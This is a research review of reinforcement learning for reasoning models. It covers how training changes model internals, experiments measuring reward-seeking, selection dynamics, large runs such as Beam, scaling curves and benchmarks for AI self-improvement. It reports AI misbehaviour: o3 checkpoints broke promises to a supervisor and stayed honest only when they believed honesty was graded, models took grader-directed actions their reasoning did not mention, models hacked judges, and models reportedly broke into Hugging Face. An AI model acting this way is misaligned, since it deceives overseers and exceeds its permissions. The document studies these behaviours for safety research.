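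Whether training can create a new feature therefore remains open. Du and colleagues describe an artificial benchmark for testing this, with features known in advance, but report no results from it. Many other studies also find that training reuses what the network already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several in which fine-tuning strengthened or bypassed existing mechanisms. Most of these studies involve other kinds of training, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

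Prediction is the least developed part of this research. Shi and colleagues came closest when they checked an intervention on two additional tests. They showed that it has effects elsewhere, but their check doesn't predict which new questions the trained model will get right.

None of these studies explains what reinforcement learning for reasoning taught a frontier-scale model. The comparison of weights in R1-Zero covered a very large model but was purely descriptive. The token swaps worked at 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues saw similar formatting features at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablation tests at those sizes were inconclusive.

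Researchers can use autoencoders to compare versions of even a large model. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to versions with further training. That work studied how misaligned behaviour spreads and didn't follow a reasoning run from one checkpoint to the next. An autoencoder trained only on the base model could also miss features that appear later. Training one on several checkpoints together would help, but companies rarely release the intermediate checkpoints of their leading models, so outside researchers usually can't do this.

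## Experiments on what the trained model aims at

Researchers who study network internals have found features that control formatting and some arithmetic, but neither these features nor a high reward shows what a trained model is aiming at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right. Nobody could tell this from its score, because running right and seeking the coin lead to the same place unless the coin is moved.

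A language model can make a similar mistake by learning to satisfy its grader, the program or judge model that scores its attempts. Suppose one policy always does the task as its developers intend, and another always does whatever the grader rewards. If the grader wrongly rejects the intended answer on 2% of problems and accepts a different one, the first policy earns an average reward of 0.98 and the second earns 1. If the grader makes no mistakes, both earn 1. As long as the second policy correctly predicts what the grader will accept, the reward never favours the first.

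This is harder to fix than the problem with the coin. Designers can move the coin around during training, and a program that only runs right will then lose reward. But a policy that follows the grader can still earn full reward when the tasks are more varied.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. "Believes" here means little more than that the model acts as if a claim were true. The grader might be a reward model used during training, an automatic test or a monitor used after release. A model may be reward-seeking when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, so any measurement applies only to the kind of task the model was tested on.

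Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A well-known program for a boat-racing game hacked its reward by sending its boat round in circles because this earned points, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model may notice that it could hard-code the answers to its tests, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and write a proper program instead. This model is reward-seeking but hasn't hacked anything, and it may behave differently once it expects no check.

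Meinke, who also co-wrote the measurement paper, applies this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training presumably never rewarded such a break-in, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. This explanation is plausible, but a single incident can't show what the models would have done if they had believed something else about the grader.

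A model's written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence about its aims. A motive named there is worth taking seriously, but the model may have motives it doesn't mention. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning graders in their reasoning. The reasoning can also become harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on verifiable rewards sets no limit on how far written reasoning can drift from normal language.

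### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and observing whether its behaviour follows. The simplest way to change those beliefs would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. This worked in one hand-picked example. The prompt asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number but also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But capable models may disbelieve such notes or recognise them as a test. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict between a grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

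The researchers therefore put the belief into the model by fine-tuning:

1. They choose two interchangeable ways of writing Python, such as building a list in a single expression (a comprehension) or with a loop.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals, set in a fictional world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. It writes a matching set in which another authority, such as users, prefers loops.
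3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets, about 20 million tokens in total. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers and never how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise just imitate the behaviour described. If G is the grader, D the other authority, f one style and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

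grader gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

The gap is +100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other authority, and zero for one that uses comprehensions 60% of the time whatever the documents contain.

The experiments include a second authority because of a problem in the early ones. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that aims only to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like it too. Documents that give the users the opposite preference rule out this explanation.

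### Promises that depend on the grader

The main experiment used checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers measured three choices of coding style on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. In comparisons without the grader, such as users against EU law, the gap changed much less during training.

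They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

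| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column is the difference in ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate of broken promises. It is calculated from the rounded rates. Højmark and colleagues use this scale for coding style because a rate that starts close to 0% or 100% has little room to change. Here both scales lead to the same conclusion. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one.

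The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't cause this. They mainly made it honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though they also described a leadership that preferred finished tasks. Such honesty may last only as long as the model expects to be graded on it.

The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. That would affect the absolute rates more than the gap between the two copies, since both were trained on text about the same subject.

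Late checkpoints might also be better at learning and using facts from documents, which would widen the gap without any change in aims. The flat results for the other authorities are only partial evidence against this, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap between them, however well it had learned the documents. All the checkpoints also come from a single training run, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had further training.

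The gap can't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Both motives would produce the same results in this experiment but could lead to different behavior once nobody was grading. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

### Testing the measurement on known cases

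Nobody knows in advance what o3 aims at, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please, so the method doesn't always point to the grader.

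Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained to hack their rewards. The gap for gpt-oss-120b on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change for a version of Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's judgement that this model had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

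The unmodified model's 33 points also matter, because they show that a model OpenAI had released to the public already leaned towards the grader on this choice. This preference about loops is harmless in itself, and it doesn't show that the released model would break a promise for the same reason.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that Anthropic gathered from its models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads this activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the internal activity away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This intervention doesn't depend on synthetic documents, so it supports the claim that representations of a grader can affect behaviour,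 but it doesn't establish that the model would side with the grader against its developers.

### A replication attempt on Olmo 3

Outside researchers can't repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints. They can run a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did this during a course on AI safety research, and the effect did not replicate. vigji published the code, the documents and every output.

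The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, while OpenAI hasn't disclosed o3's size or how much computing its training took. o3's reinforcement learning was probably far more extensive. OpenAI's earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, while the earlier Olmo model had been through none with verifiable rewards. But the Olmo model had already learned from example answers and from preferences between pairs of answers, which may have given it habits that the later training didn't displace.

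Model size could matter because the method works only if the model connects the grader in the documents with whatever scores its own work. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to understand this role better. Even in their experiments, models sometimes failed to recall the planted facts during coding tasks. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model doesn't aim for what the grader rewards or that the documents didn't change what it believes while coding. One could distinguish these explanations by training an Olmo model to aim for whatever its grader rewards, then checking whether the same documents produce a large gap.

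Reinforcement learning probably did change Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of training with verifiable rewards. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. But a model can suspect a test and still do what its user asked, so this is evidence that the model is aware of tests, not that it seeks reward.

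The Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that verifiable rewards automatically produce reward-seeking. Two days after vigji's post, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That may be true of the leading models, but the controlled evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes mainly from one o3 run.

### How training selects a trait

A theory that predicted when reward-seeking emerges would make these results easier to compare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is anything that an attempt either shows or doesn't, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, whereas most earlier discussion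 relied on verbal arguments. Its developers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

A standard selection formula, which biologists also use for inherited traits, illustrates what such a pressure can look like. Let q be the share of attempts that show the trait. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of every attempt by e^(ηA), where A is its advantage and η is the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The earlier calculation for majority voting used an update of the same form. For small steps, the change in q is

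Δq ≈ η · Cov(T, A) = η · q(1 − q) · (A_with − A_without)

Here T is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it. A_with and A_without are the average advantages of the two groups.

The covariance doesn't show that the trait caused the higher reward. If a model tends to mention the tests in the same attempts where it checks its work carefully, training will make both more common, even if only the checking raises the reward. To find out whether the trait itself raises the reward, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping everything else the same.

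The formula also treats attempts as independent, but in a real network they share parameters, so a forecast for a real model must include an estimate of the resulting spillover.

### Forecasting from the starting rate and the advantage

If the difference in advantage stays the same throughout training, the formula gives a forecast. Every step multiplies the odds of the trait by the same factor, so after n steps

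q_n / (1 − q_n) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) · e^(η · n · (A_with − A_without))

where q₀ is the share before training. In the earlier example, a grader that made mistakes on 2% of problems gave the policy that followed it an advantage of 0.02 over the policy that did the task. The table takes η as 1 and shows how common grader-following becomes from two starting rates and with two rates of grader error.

| Steps | Starts at 0.1%, 2% grader errors | Starts at 0.1%, 1% grader errors | Starts at 0.0001%, 2% grader errors |
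|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 400 | 75% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 600 | 99% | 29% | 14% |
| 800 | above 99.9% | 75% | 90% |

In the first column, the trait reaches 50% after about 345 steps. Halving the grader's errors delays this to about 691 steps, and so does making the trait a thousand times rarer at the start. The starting rate affects this time only through its logarithm, so a trait that is very rare before training can still take over if its advantage persists.

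If the developers repair the grader after 400 steps, grader-following no longer has an advantage. The formula predicts that it will then stop spreading but stay at 75% in the first column.

The formula also assumes that training includes even the rarest attempts. With 1,024 attempts per step, a trait that appears once in a million attempts would appear in only about one step in a thousand, so when it began to spread would depend on chance. Chance matters less in very large runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with more than 100 million attempts, which would include about 100 examples of such a trait even if it never became more common.

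*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses simplified models to illustrate that the winner-take-all effect seen earlier among solution methods can also apply to traits. Geodesic therefore studies the model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins, when earlier training has already set how often the model shows each trait.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

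Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could dominate even from a very low starting probability if training was varied enough.

The selection formula suggests why. Suppose a narrow rule that suits one environment starts out 100 times as common as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Both earn the same reward, and each step of practice multiplies a strategy's weight by e^0.05. After 200 steps on one environment, both have had the same practice, so the narrow rule is still 100 times as common. If the 200 steps are split equally among ten environments, each environment needs its own narrow rule, which gets 20 steps of practice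 and grows by a factor of 2.7. The general habit gets all 200 steps and grows by a factor of about 22,000, so it ends up about 80 times as common as any of the narrow rules.

This assumes that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others. In experiments on combining skills, transfer was often only partial, which would weaken the effect. The general habit of doing what the user intends also works in every environment and gets the same extra practice. Varied training can therefore explain why general strategies replace narrow rules, but which general strategy prevails depends on the starting rates and how often the grader is wrong.

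The same arithmetic could explain why the results for o3 and Olmo 3 differ. In the middle column of the table, grader-following rises by less than one percentage point in the first 200 steps and by 46 points in the last 200. A short run could therefore show little or no effect even if a longer run with the same pressures showed a large one. Testing this would require measuring the grader gap at many checkpoints of a long open run, along with how much reward the model gained on tasks where the grader was wrong.

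## What large training runs and working systems show

Most of the experiments so far trained models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, often for only a few hundred steps. Companies train much larger models for much longer, and some publish how many attempts a model made, which tasks it trained on and how much compute it used. But a company rarely repeats a large run with one thing changed, so these reports seldom show what caused an improvement.

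### More computing for rewards than for text

Lambert compares the computing that three models used, in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour).

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

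The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used. The ratio is high mainly because pretraining was short. Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning took only about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's.

Lambert also shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, combined, divide their computing. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of the total to 7%, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

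GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a processor can work on many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the processors spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating. Reflection AI, which made Beam, used up to 8,576 processors to generate attempts and 1,920 to update the model, so about 82% were generating.

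Beam's reinforcement learning would have taken about 22% as much arithmetic as its pretraining if it covered 80 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, a length invented for this rough calculation. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Reinforcement learning would therefore take eight operations per parameter for each of 4 trillion tokens, while pretraining took six for each of 23.8 trillion. The attempts would have to average about 223,000 tokens for the two totals to be equal. The calculation leaves out the text that the model reads from its tools, which would raise reinforcement learning's share.

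### The Beam run

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. According to the summary of Reflection AI's report, four weeks of reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million rollouts. A later chapter gives more than 80 million for the main training jobs, and reaches 100 million only by adding preparatory runs and a final distillation stage. Even 80 million is about 15 times the 5.3 million rollouts used to train R1-Zero. The first Inkling model, from July 2026, was trained with more than 30 million rollouts, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

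At the earlier limit of one bit per attempt, 80 million pass-or-fail rewards would carry at most 10 megabytes of information.

Beam's agentic training used a method like GRPO on tasks such as repairing software and operating a computer through text commands. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. Roughly one update in five included at least one attempt that had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest attempt would leave thousands of processors idle, so Reflection AI ran generation and training at the same time. After each update, the generating processors received the new weights and continued their unfinished attempts. A single attempt could therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model, and the average token came from a version five updates old. Reflection AI discarded attempts that passed a deadline, which may have biased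 training against slow but correct solutions.

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), Lambert was mildly pessimistic about training on tasks that take hours or days to return a result. Only a small minority of Beam's attempts took long enough to reach the lower end of that range.

### Choosing a million tasks

Reflection AI collected several million tasks from open sources, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million. To keep noise out of the rewards, it tested the graders as well as the tasks. For a software repair, the tests had to fail on the old code and pass after the known fix. For a command-line task, the reference solution had to receive full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to receive zero in all five. Other models then looked for tests that rejected valid solutions or accepted incomplete ones.

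The second requirement was that tasks be neither too hard nor too easy. Reflection AI treated a task as too hard if all or most of the attempts in a group failed, and too easy if all or most succeeded. It also removed tasks that the model could answer without written reasoning or had found a way to cheat on.

A task could have a success rate of zero because the model couldn't open a website or the memory limit was too tight, not only because the task was hard. Reflection AI used judge models to check whether groups of attempts with no successes had failed because of a difficult problem, unclear instructions, a broken environment or a faulty grader. Any of the last three would make a problem look unlearnable under every training method.

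This selection mostly avoids the problem of rare rewards by leaving out tasks that a model almost never solves. It still allows a form of curriculum, as when Reflection AI added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through the run.

Automatic tests weren't enough to prevent reward hacking, so Reflection AI also had a judge read each software or command-line solution that passed. A solution the judge flagged got the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection AI kept revising the judge's instructions as new hacks appeared.

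### Why Beam's results are hard to attribute

Beam's scores rose steadily, and Reflection AI reports no sign of a plateau. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the model solved 35% of tasks when 79% of the run was complete and 41% at the end. But the harder software tasks joined the training mixture between those two measurements. The mixture changed five times during the run, so the scores reflect new data as well as more training. Separating the two effects would require a second run that kept the old mixture.

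Publication is also selective, which probably makes large-scale training look more dependable than it is. Reflection AI describes three versions of Beam's conversational training. In the first, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its judge. In the second, quality soon levelled off. The third worked, and a company with only the first two would have had less reason to publish anything.

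Scores from outside testers show that the size of a reinforcement learning run is a poor guide to the quality of the model. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Beam scores 18 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 11th of the 12 open-weight models it lists. Inkling 2 Small, which had far less reinforcement learning, scored 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The models also differ in architecture, pretraining and data, so this doesn't show that Beam's training was wasted. Beam's makers also had a different aim, which Marshall (2026) describes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* as a bet that customers will care about how many tokens each finished task takes.

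### Scaling curves

A scaling curve predicts how much a model will improve with more computing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit this formula to the pass rate R after an amount of computing C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A change in the training recipe can raise the ceiling, speed up progress towards it, or both.

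The table applies the formula to three invented recipes that start at 20%, with B = 2. C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours for the fast recipe and 6,000 for the slow ones.

| GPU-hours | Fast, ceiling 50% | Slow, ceiling 50% | Slow, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 55% |
| 64,000 | 50% | 50% | 60% |

A team that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast recipe, even though the recipe with the higher ceiling is ahead at 16,000 GPU-hours. Many of the training experiments described earlier were short, so some of the methods that did best in them may have learned faster without being better in the long run.

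Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters, using maths problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. In three repeats of a shorter run, the estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and comes closer to a controlled experiment at scale than any company's account of a single model.

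Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the program that generates attempts and the one that trains on them then calculated more similar probabilities for each token. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the compute. Changing how advantages are normalised, which is where GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ, made little difference.

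However, a ceiling depends on the whole recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their best recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even computing the last layer at higher precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model in these tests. They measured the ceiling on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so it doesn't predict how well the model will do on other tasks.

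*The Art of Scaling* extrapolated by only a factor of two in its largest forecast. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found forecasts over the same range reliable in maths but more variable in coding and planning. It also found that the plateau usually appears too late for most training budgets to reach. Several teams therefore fit a simpler formula in which each doubling of computing adds the same number of percentage points to the pass rate. That can't continue indefinitely, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. But an S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint when computing is on a logarithmic scale, so results from that part fit both formulas equally well. The absence of a plateau in Beam's run is therefore weak evidence about how much further it would improve with more training.

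### Ord's argument and later runs

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that cheap gains from larger runs were nearly over. He started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, but training it with 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. A later chart that included o3 fitted this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more training.

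Early reasoning models could afford such increases because their reinforcement learning cost so little compared with pretraining. If r is the ratio of the two costs, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

This is 1.4 at R1's ratio of 5% and 5.5 when the two costs are equal. At the ratios in Lambert's table, it is 6.7 for Beam and 8.2 for Inkling 2 Small. GPU-hours are a suitable measure here because companies pay for processors even when they are idle. Ord expected leading companies to reach equal costs soon. The later runs support that part of the argument and show that companies have been willing to go beyond equal costs.

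Ord's second claim is that most future gains will require models to write more, which makes every use more expensive. The evidence is mixed. Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher than its predecessor, Inkling-Small, but wrote about 150,000 tokens per task instead of 37,000. It also has about twice as many parameters (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026; *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026) and more efficient pretraining, so longer answers are only one possible cause of the gain. Beam, which Reflection AI trained with a penalty for length, became more accurate at similar answer lengths and could match its earlier performance with fewer tokens. Ord's argument allows for this, since ten times more training should be worth about three times more thinking, but Beam's results show that longer answers aren't the only way to benefit from training.

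Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Ord's estimate relies mostly on slopes in one company's charts, and Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that such slopes change with the recipe and the stage of training. Testing the estimate would require varying how much one model is trained on a fixed dataset and measuring each version at several answer lengths.

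In the article on information per token discussed earlier, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord guesses that training on long tasks will produce deep skills in the areas companies choose, with fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere.

Beam provides some evidence against this. For about a quarter of the run, it trained only on maths, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores held steady. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web search, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 while reinforcement learning included no search tasks. But the model had already seen examples from every training area during fine-tuning, and both searching and programming involve using tools over many steps. The result shows transfer to a related skill, which is much narrower than the range of abilities that came with pretraining.

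### Merging specialist teachers

Several companies now train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then combine them into one. Lambert traces the method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models among the models trained with it. It works like the on-policy distillation described earlier, except that the student has a different teacher for each kind of task.

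Beam had two teachers, one for agentic tasks and reasoning and one for conversation and safety. The first teacher always supervised maths and programming tasks, and the second always supervised safety tasks. For instructions and long documents, each attempt was equally likely to go to either teacher. The student's only reward came from the teachers. The table compares scores after this stage, with a dash where a teacher didn't supervise the area.

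| Test | Agentic teacher | Conversation teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The student kept most of both teachers' abilities. Some of this came from fine-tuning beforehand on the teachers' written answers, although Reflection AI found that fine-tuning alone didn't recover the performance of both. The student's lead over its teachers on SWE-Bench Pro is surprising for a model trained to imitate them, but the scores are reported without margins of error, and the student trailed them on the other software test.

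Reflection AI also checked whether a prompt's appearance affected which teacher the student behaved like. Placing hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations did not significantly reduce performance. But models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format, which suggests that behavior learned from the agentic teacher was hard to override.

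Distillation transfers skills that reinforcement learning has already produced, so developers still have to train the teachers first. Thinking Machines Lab instead trained Inkling 2 Small in what it calls a "large, unified RL run". The two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which approach is better.

### Learning from users

A model could also learn from the people who use it. Interconnects distinguishes this from longer training runs that let a company release new versions more often. Users may see steady improvement in both cases, but only learning from users draws on the results of the model's work in the world. Lambert argued in 2025 that building a model that permanently learns from its failures in use would require an unpredictable scientific breakthrough.

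Beam's conversational training used human feedback in a more limited way. Every two weeks, annotators rated pairs of answers from the latest versions on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. Reflection AI used the ratings to recalibrate its judge models, which then supplied the training rewards. At first, people cared most that an answer covered every part of the request, but as the model improved, they cared more that it stayed focused. A judge calibrated only once would therefore have rewarded the wrong balance. The recalibrated judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, and human raters chose it in 56.3%.

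Reflection AI drew its prompts for instruction training from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The users' requests were realistic, but new graders determined what counted as a good answer.

Direct rewards from users would be plentiful but hard to trust, because rewarding a model for approval or continued use may encourage flattery as much as help. Lambert compares a model that learns from each person to social media feeds, which adapt quickly to what holds someone's attention. In the same post, Lambert suggests a safer alternative: memory features, which let a model refer to past corrections without changing its weights.

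### Agents that improve AI systems

In the self-training experiments described earlier, a model generated its own questions or rewards within a fixed training procedure that people had designed. An agent that does AI research can change the procedure itself, for example by choosing new training data or rewriting the code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, calls improvement recursive only if a gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. R-Zero got better at maths over several rounds, but nothing in its results suggests that it got better at training itself. The survey finds that some systems, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement.

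Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, test some of the skills that such a system would need. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing models and making them run faster. An agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours on one advanced processor, or the equivalent, to improve it. A hidden test then measures how much of the distance to a perfect score it has closed:

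score = (result − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the score is 63/89, or 71%. A result below the baseline gets a negative score.

Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. Agents made more progress on infrastructure and post-training tasks than on pretraining tasks, where no model averaged more than 6.2%. Common failures included stopping early, testing unpromising ideas and taking shortcuts.

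Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. Their scores show plenty of room for improvement, but a score of 29.7% doesn't mean the agent does 30% of what a human researcher could. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, and reviewers admitted only tasks that were still hard for leading models. The small budget also rules out experiments at anything near Beam's scale.

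A higher score wouldn't establish recursive improvement either, because the benchmark doesn't use an agent's improvements to build the next agent. But it can track how quickly the necessary skills are developing. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9% on it.
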